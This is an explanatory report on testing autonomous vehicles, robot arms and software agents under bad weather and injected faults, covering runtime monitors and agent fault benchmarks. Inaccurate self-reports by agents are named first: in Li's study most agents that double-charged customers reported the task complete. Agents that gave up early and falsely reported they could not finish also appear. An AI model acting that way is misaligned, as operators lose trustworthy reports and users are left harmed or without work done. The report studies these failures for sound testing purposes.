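A system can suddenly leave its intended operating conditions for reasons other than weather, as when a power cut left traffic signals dark in San Francisco. Regulators don't always require tests of such exits. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has refused to require tests in weather for which a drone isn't approved.

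### From altered recordings to real fog

The cheapest method is graded corruption. Testers take sensor recordings made in good conditions, alter them at several levels of severity, run the software on each version and compare its output with the output on the clean recording. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with camera and lidar recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of drives. The simulated fog cut visibility to 300, 150 and 50 metres, and the simulated snow fell at 5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour. The fog in the images was matched to the fog in the lidar data. Otherwise, the software could have relied on one sensor unaffected by the weather.

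Automatic domain randomisation builds new scenes instead of altering old ones. Testers list what can vary and set a range for each item. A program then draws a value from each range, runs the scene and repeats this thousands of times. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the list should include properties of the vehicle, such as sensor noise and actuator limits, as well as light, weather and terrain. The guidebook also warns that choosing realistic ranges takes expert knowledge. If the program drew rainfall evenly between 0 and 50 millimetres an hour, 95% of the scenes would lie outside the drone's domain, and the average result would mostly reflect performance in storms.

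Boundary search looks for the conditions in which performance changes fastest. Suppose the testers want to know how much wind the drone can land in, and they simulate 200 landings at each wind speed they try. They start with a coarse grid:

| Wind (metres a second) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landings | 100% | 99% | 97% | 41% | 3% |

The steepest drop is between 8 and 12 metres a second, so they try 10 and get 90%. Most of the drop is then between 10 and 12, so they try 11 and get 72%. If the requirement is 90%, the boundary is at about 10 metres a second. They found it by testing 7 wind speeds instead of all 17 whole-number speeds. The saving grows quickly as they add more factors.

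The search never tried 6 metres a second. If gusts at that speed made the airframe sway, the testers would miss it, so they should add some random test points. The testers also depend on the simulator being accurate near the boundary. The guidebook recommends using the results to choose where to test in the real world, which here would mean flying in winds of 8 to 12 metres a second.

For real trials, the team flies the route in clear conditions first, then repeats it in rain, fog or darkness while instruments record the rainfall, visibility or light level. The team needs these measurements to compare the flights with the simulated ones. Night flights are easy to schedule, but natural fog may lift before the drone is ready. A fog chamber provides fog when the team needs it but limits how far the drone can fly. In a chamber 30 metres long, the team can check whether the drone detects a wall,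 but not whether it can stop from cruising speed, which takes 90 metres.

### What the clean score leaves out

Liu and colleagues tested six models that detect objects by combining camera and lidar data. On clean data, the models scored between 69.1 and 74.0 out of 100. Averaged over 16 kinds of corruption, including weather and sensor faults, their scores fell to between 39 and 49. The best model on clean data, Is-Fusion, was not the best on corrupted data. It averaged 46.0 there, while CMT, which scored 72.9 on clean data, averaged 49.0.

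Detection held steady in fog with 300 and 150 metres of visibility but dropped sharply at 50 metres, a threshold the averages do not show. Testers who had stopped at 150 metres might have concluded that fog hardly mattered. The team also tested four models that map lanes and road edges, and snow cut their scores from 62–74 to 19–24.

Results for robot arms vary even more. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They took simulated household tasks and changed one of seven things at a time, including the camera's position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose and the placement of objects. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants, and later developers have also used it. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results for a policy called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy also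 called ΔWAM. The table shows success rates in per cent for these two policies, as given in those papers, and for two of the original ten.

| Policy | Clean | Starting pose | Camera | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 96.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

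The clean scores differ by four points, but the scores for a changed starting pose run from 6 to 96. ΔWAM has nearly solved this problem, which the older policies failed at, but it does worse than the other three when objects move. Another 2026 policy, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, lost only half a point to sensor noise but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. Fei and colleagues call some of their changes modest, which seems too mild a word for the camera changes. They moved the camera within cones of 15 to 75 degrees and up to twice as far from the scene, much more than a knock from a passing trolley would move it.

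A policy can also pass one of these tests by ignoring the input that the test changes. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by only about 16 points because the policy was ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined the arm usually still went for the original item.

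Training one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations in varied scenes raised its success rate from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera. But the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. The extra demonstrations did not vary the starting pose, and success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice on the kinds of change being tested, and is weak evidence of how the arm would handle a change absent from its training.

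### Noticing that the domain has ended

A system that can't cope with a change may still be safe if it detects the change in time. Some inputs lie outside the domain the system was built for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car built for Europe. Other inputs lie within the domain but are unlike anything in the training data, such as a European sign in a style that the developers never collected. A detector for one kind of input will not necessarily work for the other.

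Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both kinds of alarm on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating domain required clear daylight and a position and tilt within a set landing cone, up to three nautical miles from the runway. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, showing 79 runways that were not in the training images. The detector made an error on about 20% of the test images.

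They then added three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the landing cone. Another measured simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected values that were rare in training. A third examined the detector's internal values and rejected those unlike the values it had produced when it was right. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good results rejected |
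|---|---|---|---|
| Position and tilt | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting 408 at random would have caught about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors caught. Of the images the monitors accepted, 18% still contained an error, compared with 20% without any monitor.

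This is partly because the position monitor detects departures from the landing cone, not the detector's errors. It catches every departure if the position data are right, but the detector often works outside the cone and fails inside it. A test should therefore score detecting departures and catching detector errors separately.

Dario and colleagues next altered the test images with fog, blur, excess brightness and noise, each at three levels. The position monitor had no weather data, so it could not respond to any of these changes, even though the written domain excluded fog. In the thickest fog, the image-property monitor caught 281 of 293 errors per 1,000 images, but it also rejected 666 of the 707 images that the detector had handled correctly. This is the right behaviour if fog is outside the domain, but it would make the system useless to an operator who wanted approval to operate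 in fog. The monitor caught only 89 of 242 errors in the lightest fog and 60 of 386 with a medium frosted-glass blur.

The monitor of internal values was the most selective on the ordinary images but did badly on the altered ones. With the strongest noise, it caught 47 of 816 errors. Testers who had tried it only in normal conditions would have picked it as the best of the three. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. However, they scored each image separately. A real landing approach produces many images in a row, so an aircraft could ignore an isolated rejection.

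### A helicopter among the tumbleweed

Flight tests of an autonomous helicopter show that a system can handle the hazard people feared yet fail on something ordinary. In the doctoral thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020) analysed 21 flights of a UH-1 helicopter fitted with software from Aurora Flight Sciences. The helicopter had to choose a spot in an unprepared field and land there, a decision the US Navy normally leaves to a fully qualified pilot. A safety pilot was on board throughout.

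Six flights took place in controlled conditions, mostly in December 2017 and January 2018 in Virginia. The test team placed plastic cases in the landing zone to see whether the software would avoid them, and drove a golf cart into the zone during the approach to see whether the software would abandon the landing. The helicopter landed itself 33 times without violating a landing requirement. By the formula used earlier for lost links, the failure rate could still be as high as 8.7%, and this limit applies only to similar landing zones.

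In April and May 2018, the helicopter flew 15 times and made 46 autonomous landings at a Marine base in the Californian desert, where Marines chose many of the landing zones. The developers worried most that dust thrown up by the rotor would block the lidar. It didn't, and the helicopter completed a landing even when the dust hid the ground entirely from the crew.

Shrubs caused the trouble, because the software treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle and ruled out the area around it. On the first desert flight, it accepted only two of four landing zones. A pilot would know that the rotor's downdraught blows tumbleweed aside, but nobody had programmed that into the software. On another flight, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, which is their standard practice. The software registered the sandbags as obstructions and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took over.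 The safety pilot also had to land manually to deliver water to Marines in the field, because the foliage left no spot that the software would accept.

Costello judged the system unsuitable for the task, and the senior officers he consulted, who certify pilots, agreed unanimously that it had not met their standard. None of its landing choices in the desert would have been unsafe, but it mistook usable ground for ground outside its limits (a false exit), so the delivery would not have arrived.

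In a more dangerous failure, the helicopter headed for trees on the outbound leg of two of the six controlled flights, and the safety pilot took over. The lidar had detected the trees, but the software needed several seconds to add them to its map and plan a way round. Both flights still passed every landing criterion tested, because this happened before the landing. The developers added a delay after take-off and did not see the problem again.

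The evidence is limited because the helicopter was a technology demonstrator with deliberately large safety margins, one test pilot flew every flight, and Costello applied the military's test categories to the data afterwards. A developer could fix the problem with shrubs by changing the threshold, but would then have to check that the helicopter didn't land on a tree stump.

### A weak laser in fog

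Changed surroundings and faults can occur together, and tests of each one alone may give no warning of the result. A lidar in fog is a simple case. The strength of the returning pulse is roughly proportional to

e^(−2αR) / R²

where R is the distance to the object and α measures how much light the fog removes per metre. Suppose the delivery drone's lidar can detect a wall at 100 metres in clear air. An ageing laser with half the power shortens that to 71 metres. Fog with about 100 metres of visibility (α = 0.03) shortens it to 35 metres. With both, the range is 29 metres, which is better than the 25 metres one would get by multiplying the two reductions.

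But whether the drone crashes depends on whether it can stop in time. At 15 metres a second, with 0.6 seconds to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 31.5 metres. It can stop with the weak laser alone or in the fog alone, but it will hit the wall if both occur at once. Tests that measure only sensor range would miss this interaction, because the effects on the sensor don't compound.

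In bad weather, a second sensor helps only if it still works. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes radar as inherently resilient to poor visibility, but according to *RAF* (2026), lidar and newer radar that also measures height can get few or no returns from objects in bad weather. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) argue that many methods are vulnerable because they assume every sensor is always available. They tested their own method in various weather conditions with sensors degraded or missing.

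Liu and colleagues found that losing some camera images or some lidar returns had little effect on object detection, but losing both at once substantially worsened it. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports larger drops in detection performance when both kinds of data are corrupted.

Fei and colleagues measured all 15 pairs of six changes on OpenVLA-OFT. If two changes act independently, the success rate with both should be

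s(A and B) = s(A) × s(B) / s(clean)

With the policy's clean score of 97.1%, three of the pairs work out like this:

| Pair | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and sensor noise | 60% | 54% |
| Background and camera position | 51% | 38% |
| Starting pose and camera position | 23% | 19% |

All 15 pairs had success rates below the expected figure, and Fei and colleagues found the interaction statistically significant in 12 of them. The effects therefore compounded, though often by only a few points. This conclusion depends on how the expected figure is calculated. Adding the losses would predict a success rate below zero for the last pair, and the arm did well by that standard. Of these pairs, lighting with sensor noise is the closest to a weak sensor in bad weather, but the test used an arm at a table, and the size of the interaction could be quite different for a vehicle.

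In his thesis, Costello also tries to set a limit for combined sensor errors. In simulation, one aircraft tracked another with radar and an infrared sensor, and he ran all 729 combinations of six error sizes. He fitted equations that predict the error in the combined track, and experts decided how large an error would make the pilot's decision unsound. This approach lets testers set one limit for the whole set of sensors, whereas separate limits could allow several small errors to add up to a large one.

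### Does an average on artificial weather predict anything?

An average score on artificial corruptions may be a poor predictor of real-world performance because it depends on the mix of corruptions tested. ABot-M0 succeeded in 80% of the LIBERO-Plus variants, but nearly a third of the variants involved a moved camera or a new starting pose, its two weakest areas. In a factory where neither ever changes, the same results would average 88%. If those two changes made up two thirds of the cases, the average would be 71%. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty. If testers know how often each category occurs in service, they can correct for the mix by weighting the categories accordingly.

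They can't correct for unrealistic fog in the same way. The gap between synthetic and real images can be wide even without any weather. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues left out the dataset's real footage because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images and would have had to adapt it. Published tests also rarely use real data on bad weather. *SAMFusion* (2025) notes that developers typically check the robustness of sensor fusion only on data collected in good weather.

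None of these studies ran the same system in matched artificial and real weather, so they can't show how well artificial tests predict real performance. Their more specific findings still seem useful. A sharp drop in performance between 150 and 50 metres of visibility, or a policy that fails when the camera moves, gives a test team a good reason to try those conditions in the real world. The average result is less trustworthy, especially as an estimate of recovery probability.

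Artificial changes also cover only the conditions that someone thought to program. The helicopter's developers had worried about dust, but simulating ten levels of dust would not have revealed the problem with sandbags. The problem emerged because Marines prepared a landing site in their usual way. It makes sense to let future users choose some of the sites and conditions for real trials without telling the developers in advance.

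## Injected tool failures and changed interfaces for software agents

An AI agent that works through software depends on other people's computers, which can fail just as a robot's motors or lidar can. In a typical agent, a language model reads the task and requests an action, and a surrounding program called the harness passes the request to a tool. The tool might search the web, query a database or charge a card. Its reply goes back to the model, which then requests the next action. Many tools are reached over a network, so a task can fail even if the model makes no mistake.

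The drone's anomalous conditions have rough counterparts here:

| Condition | Example | On the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply within 30 seconds | Sensor dropout |
| Rate limit | The service refuses requests for the next minute | A motor that responds late |
| Partial or malformed reply | A list of flights that breaks off halfway | A corrupted message |
| Stale reply | Last week's price, presented as current | A frozen position |
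| Changed interface | The field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" | A garden that has changed since the survey |

A timeout comes with an error message, but a stale price does not, so an agent has to infer that the price is out of date. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) built a set of fault tests around this distinction. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) injected 12 types of fault into the tool replies that five agents received. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data rather than crashing.

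### Accuracy with faults, divided by accuracy without

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness by comparing an agent's accuracy in altered conditions with its accuracy in ordinary ones, A₀:

R(fault) = min(A(fault) / A₀, 1)

R(environment) = min(A(environment) / A₀, 1)

R(prompt) = min(A(prompt) / A₀, 1)

An agent that solves 80% of its tasks without faults and 72% with them has a fault robustness of 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better with faults, which can happen by chance.

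The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench includes 50 tasks that simulate airline customer service, but the researchers used only 26 because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

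In the fault tests, every tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25% and rate limits 20%, and the rest were network errors and damaged or empty replies. The environment tests changed the form of the data but not its meaning. In one example, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", the field names changed, and the whole reply was wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. For the prompt tests, a language model reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

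Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to faults and changed environments, but scores for prompt robustness varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can handle technical failures but have trouble with rephrased requests.

This may be partly because few faults reached the agents, whereas every task in the prompt tests was reworded. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so at a fault rate of 0.2, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) return a fault to the agent. A ten-call task would then have about a 19% chance of including at least one such fault, and an agent that failed every time it received one would still score about 0.81. In the accompanying description, the agent does the retrying, so 89%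 of ten-call tasks would include a fault. The near-perfect scores are much stronger evidence that agents can handle faults if the description is correct than if the pseudocode is.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested harsher faults, mostly permanent ones that retrying can't clear, and the results were very different. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its fault-free score than one with 20 billion. Some of the drop in scores was probably unavoidable, since an agent can't finish a task if the only tool for it is permanently broken.

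### Did reliability rise with capability?

Over the 24 months of model releases that Rabanser and colleagues cover, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

This result is limited evidence about fault handling, because fault robustness makes up only one ninth of the overall reliability score. Overall reliability is the average of three scores, for consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is itself the average of the three ratios. Robustness on GAIA was one of the few measures that clearly improved over time. Outcome consistency was among the weak spots. For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)², so an agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

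Because agents are this inconsistent, testers need repeated fault-free runs of each task, as they do for a drone in gusty wind.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make agents reliable, since an agent that is always right is also consistent, but they point out that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a known set of tasks and the other on a different set each day, and only the first agent's failures are easy to guard against.

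### Repetition, rewording and faults together

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) varies three things at once: the number of runs of a task (k), how heavily the instructions are reworded (ε), and how often faults occur (λ). Its reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), is the average chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, R is 81% for k = 2.

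For each tool call, the injector draws a random number to decide whether a fault occurs and which one. If a retry can clear the fault, as with a timeout, the injector returns an error message without running the tool. For a lasting fault such as stale data, it runs the tool and alters the reply. At λ = 0.2, the injector is set to add a fault to 17.5% of calls.

Aayush Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording tested. A separate experiment isolated the types of fault, with 80 runs for each:

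| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

He concludes that rate limits do the most damage because agents tend to give up instead of waiting. But the results for rate limits and the mixture differ by only two runs. Even the four-run gap between rate limits and timeouts would occur about one time in five if the two were equally hard.

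He also compared two ways of organising an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. This difference could also be due to chance, although *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise found that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable.

The study is more useful for its method than for its numbers, because it used five tasks in each area, two runs per setting and models from 2024. Several groups have since tested much newer models, mostly on a kind of fault that neither of these benchmarks includes.

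### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent has to renew a customer's subscription for $1,200. It calls the payment tool, the payment service charges the card, and the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. After 30 seconds, the agent receives a timeout error. It would receive the same error if the request had never arrived or were still waiting in a queue.

| What the agent does next | Request never arrived | Paid, but the reply was lost | Request still in the queue |
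|---|---|---|---|
| Retries blindly | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Assumes it has paid | No payment | One payment | One payment |
| Checks the records, retries if no payment shows | One payment | One payment | Two payments |
| Retries with the same idempotency key | One payment | One payment | One payment |

An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service acts on each key only once and returns the original result for any repeat. The approach in the last row works only if the first request included the same key.

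Suppose 100 such calls time out, and the payment went through in 60 of them but never arrived in the other 40. An agent that retries blindly renews all 100 subscriptions, so it scores 100% on a test that checks only whether the subscription is active. But it has charged 60 customers twice, so its recovery probability is 0.40. An agent that stops and asks a person each time charges nobody twice, but it scores zero on the same test because it completes no renewals by itself.

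In both ReliabilityBench and the pseudocode from Rabanser and colleagues, a call that times out never runs. The case in the middle column of the table therefore cannot occur, and retrying blindly is always safe. An agent tuned to do well on these tests could learn to retry blindly, which is the wrong habit for payments.

### What current models do

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a simulated set of services, including billing, email and software deployment, with a hidden ledger that records every action actually carried out. An extra charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. For the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the results were:

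| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Carried out | Server error | 8% |
| Carried out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Delivered twice by the network | Success | 74% |

These models nearly always checked the records before retrying, which solves the first case. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs. But checking doesn't help when the first request is still on its way, because the records don't show it yet. Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated the action in 68% of these delayed cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no warning, and only a key attached in advance can prevent the duplicate.

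*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for lost replies. It pairs each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task and counts recovery only where the agent succeeded without the fault. This conditional recovery rate can differ a lot from the simple ratio of successes with faults to successes without them. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without faults. With faults, it solves 60 of those 80 and 12 of the other 20. The simple ratio is 72/80 = 0.90, but the conditional recovery rate is 60/80 = 0.75.

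With a fixed rule that re-sent any failed call up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of its fault-free runs but recovered in 21% of the matching runs with a lost reply. It produced duplicates in 66% of all faulty runs. The retry rule probably explains most of the difference from Li's figures. In Li's main experiment, the model decided what to do after an error. When Li added automatic retries underneath the model, the share of runs with every action completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Any test description should therefore include the harness's retry settings.

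The timing of a fault matters here as much as it did for the drones. Averaged over Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the same retry rule recovered in 78% of runs when the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, and in 21% when the reply was lost after the change. Sah and colleagues used only 12 workflows for these tests, so the figures could shift a good deal with other tasks, but a gap that wide is unlikely to disappear.

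### Why checking cannot be enough

Li proves that no amount of checking solves the delayed case unless the length of the delay has a known limit. Suppose an agent always completes a payment within ten minutes, even if its first request is lost. When that happens, it must send a second request within those ten minutes. Now suppose the first request is instead stuck in a queue for eleven minutes. Until it goes through, every check gives the same result as if it had been lost, so the agent sends a second request and the customer pays twice. A longer time limit fails in the same way if the delay is longer too. In general, if the agent finishes within time T and the records lag by λ (here a delay, not a fault level), any request delayed by more than T + λ produces a duplicate.

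Waiting works well if the limit is known and short. With the delay fixed at 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When Li let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours, a rule that waited an hour got 84% right and took an average of 50 simulated minutes. Automatically attaching keys to every request got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

After Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of those runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remedy for this fault therefore lies mostly in the design of the service, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

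Idempotency keys prevent a second payment, but the agent can't use them to determine whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separated the two problems by replaying recorded model requests through different versions of the software that runs the tools. When replies were lost or late, the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and the fully protected version in none. A version that had keys but never checked the outcome with the service also produced no duplicates, but it left the outcome unknown in every trial that ran to completion. Because the model's requests were fixed in advance, these results measure the surrounding software and not the model's judgement.

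The full protection ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as finished without a stored record, so it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu injected faults into the storage.

### Stop, undo, report or ask

A drone in a safe state is on the ground with its motors off. A software agent has no single equivalent, and each candidate can go wrong:

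| Safe state | After the timed-out payment | When it is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Send no more requests | The subscription lapses, or other work is half done |
| Undo | Refund the extra charge | The action can't be reversed, like a sent email |
| Report | State that the outcome is unknown | The report is wrong, or nobody reads it |
| Ask | Wait for a person to check the payment records | Nobody answers in time |

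It is especially doubtful that an agent should stop in the middle of a change. In four workflows, Sah and colleagues interrupted the service partway through an operation, and retrying blindly never recovered a run. Checking before retrying recovered 26% of the runs, all of them in a workflow for deploying software to the cloud. In another workflow, the interruption left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the agent had no permitted way to clear it. An agent that stopped there would leave the system locked for everyone else.

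An agent's reports are only as accurate as the information it has. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate payment, the agent reported that the task was complete. An operator who relied on these reports would learn of the duplicate payments from customers.

Asking a human operator worked better than looking up past actions. Some of Li's services offered no way to look up past actions, and on these the strongest models asked a simulated operator in 87% of the runs in which a faulty request had gone through. They produced duplicates in 13% of those runs, compared with about 30% for unprotected actions that they could look up themselves. The operator always had the true records and answered within 15 simulated minutes, which many companies could not promise at night.

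An agent can also stop too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) injected faults into a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and tested whether advice helped agents recover. The advice listed the unfinished steps and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." With GPT-4o mini, the advice lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points compared with a neutral reminder to continue. In all 20 cases where only the reminder led to success, the service had imposed a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the advised agents made no further tool calls and reported that they could not finish. The closing instruction is a likely cause, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

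Newer models did better on these small tasks. In later experiments with a revised recovery policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, with or without advice. The prompt gave them the exact text to enter, so this shows they can carry out a known procedure despite a brief fault, but not that they can work out a new plan.

### Whether the scores reward a safe stop

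Most of these benchmarks mainly reward finishing the task. The robustness ratios of Rabanser and colleagues depend only on accuracy, so an agent that halts safely after a fault scores the same as one that does damage. Rabanser and colleagues score rule violations and the severity of harm separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Aayush Gupta's published check for a flight booking tests whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat on the right flight, which would not catch a second booking on another flight.

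Li's ledger detects duplicates, and agents can list uncertain actions in their final report, but the main score requires every action to be complete. Sachin Gupta included cases where the agent loses its permissions partway through and cannot finish. Every model scored zero on them, although he notes that stopping and reporting the problem may be the right response.

A fairer test would sort the runs into four groups: finished correctly, stopped safely with a true report, stopped without a true report, and caused damage. If 100 runs split 70, 15, 5 and 10, the agent finished 70% of its tasks and its recovery probability is 0.85. As with the drones, testers need both figures. They also need to mix faults that clear within seconds with faults that never clear. Otherwise, an agent could score well by always retrying or by always giving up.

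## Flight, road and sea trials with failures induced on purpose

Crashing a simulated drone does no damage, but in a live trial the team has to make part of a real vehicle fail and still bring the vehicle back. Testers can usually choose between a fault they can undo immediately and a more realistic one.

| Condition | Easy to undo | Closer to a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Motor failure | Software withholds the motor's command | Jam the propeller or take it off |
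| Lost satellite positioning | Software hides the receiver's data from the autonomy | Transmit a jamming signal |
| Lost link | Software discards the messages | Jam the radio or switch off the transmitter |
| Faulty sensor | Software replaces the readings | Cover, unplug or damage the sensor |
| Collision course | A simulated aircraft appears in the sensor data | Fly a second real aircraft |

The methods in the middle column leave the hardware healthy, so the team can restore normal operation within a fraction of a second. They also don't reproduce every effect of a real failure. For example, if software stops a motor, the speed sensor shows that it isn't turning, whereas a motor that loses its propeller still spins but produces no thrust.

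According to *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025), the law forbids transmitting interference in the satellite-positioning bands, which leaves developers short of field data. Jammertest 2024, an open event in the Norwegian village of Bleik, allowed real jamming and spoofing (the broadcast of false satellite signals). With transmitters on a mountaintop and receivers on a car roof, researchers could study what it took to mislead a receiver and how it recovered. A trial of a driverless car would also have to record how the car responded to the wrong positions.

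### Getting the vehicle back

The usual safeguards are a closed range, a safety pilot with a radio override, a boundary the vehicle may not cross, a runtime assurance monitor and a way to end the run. *Aero-VPA* (2026) sets out a typical plan for a fast autonomous drone. The drone would fly first on a tether and then inside a net, and its speed limit would rise from 1 to 3 to 5 metres a second only after it met the criteria at each level. The team would then add foam obstacles, stall the onboard computer's calculations and interrupt the link, before finally flying the drone in a forest. None of these flights has taken place yet, because the plan bars real flights until the system passes its earlier tests, and 22% to 43% of the simulated missions still ended in a crash with the safety monitor running.

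A human override can be too slow. Suppose the delivery drone tumbles when testers stop a motor, and the safety pilot takes two seconds to restart the motor. In that time, the drone free-falls about 20 metres and reaches about 20 metres a second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 40 metres, so a drone that started at its 60-metre cruising height would reach the ground just as it stopped falling.

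A monitor that restored the motor after half a second would need about 4 metres of height, but it might end the run before the drone could recover on its own. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, found that a simulated four-rotor drone took nearly three seconds to steady itself after losing a propeller. Giving the delivery drone three seconds to recover would take about 130 metres. Testers therefore have to set the monitor's limits and the starting height together.

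### Four planned failures in deep space

NASA induced failures on a working spacecraft in May 1999. Deep Space 1 was carrying an experimental program called Remote Agent, which received goals such as photographing asteroids for navigation and worked out the commands for itself. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that they could not count on anything breaking during the experiment, so they fed the program false readings that matched the failures they wanted. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a release from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, lists four:

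| Simulated failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| Electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| Sensor failed | Identified the sensor, not the device it measured, as faulty |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to another set of thrusters |

Ground controllers could cut Remote Agent off at any time. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that all its communication with the spacecraft passed through one small manager program, and that this control helped persuade the mission's managers to allow the experiment. The spacecraft's ordinary fault protection also stayed active, with slightly higher thresholds so that Remote Agent could respond first. If a fault lasted too long, the fault protection would shut Remote Agent down.

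The managers did not want the camera switched off because they were worried about the effect on its temperature. The team therefore kept the "stuck on" fault active for the whole two-day scenario, so that Remote Agent could not turn the camera off.

Less than 24 hours into the experiment, Remote Agent failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock, and ground controllers stopped the run. The team wrote a fix, but the managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. Three days later, the spacecraft flew a new six-hour scenario with the bug still in place. A message with an important reading never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error was harmless, but Bernard and colleagues had not found out why the message was lost when they wrote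 their report.

Remote Agent handled all four of the failures its team had planned, but neither of the two unplanned ones. JPL reported that the experiment met all its objectives, which was true by the agreed list.

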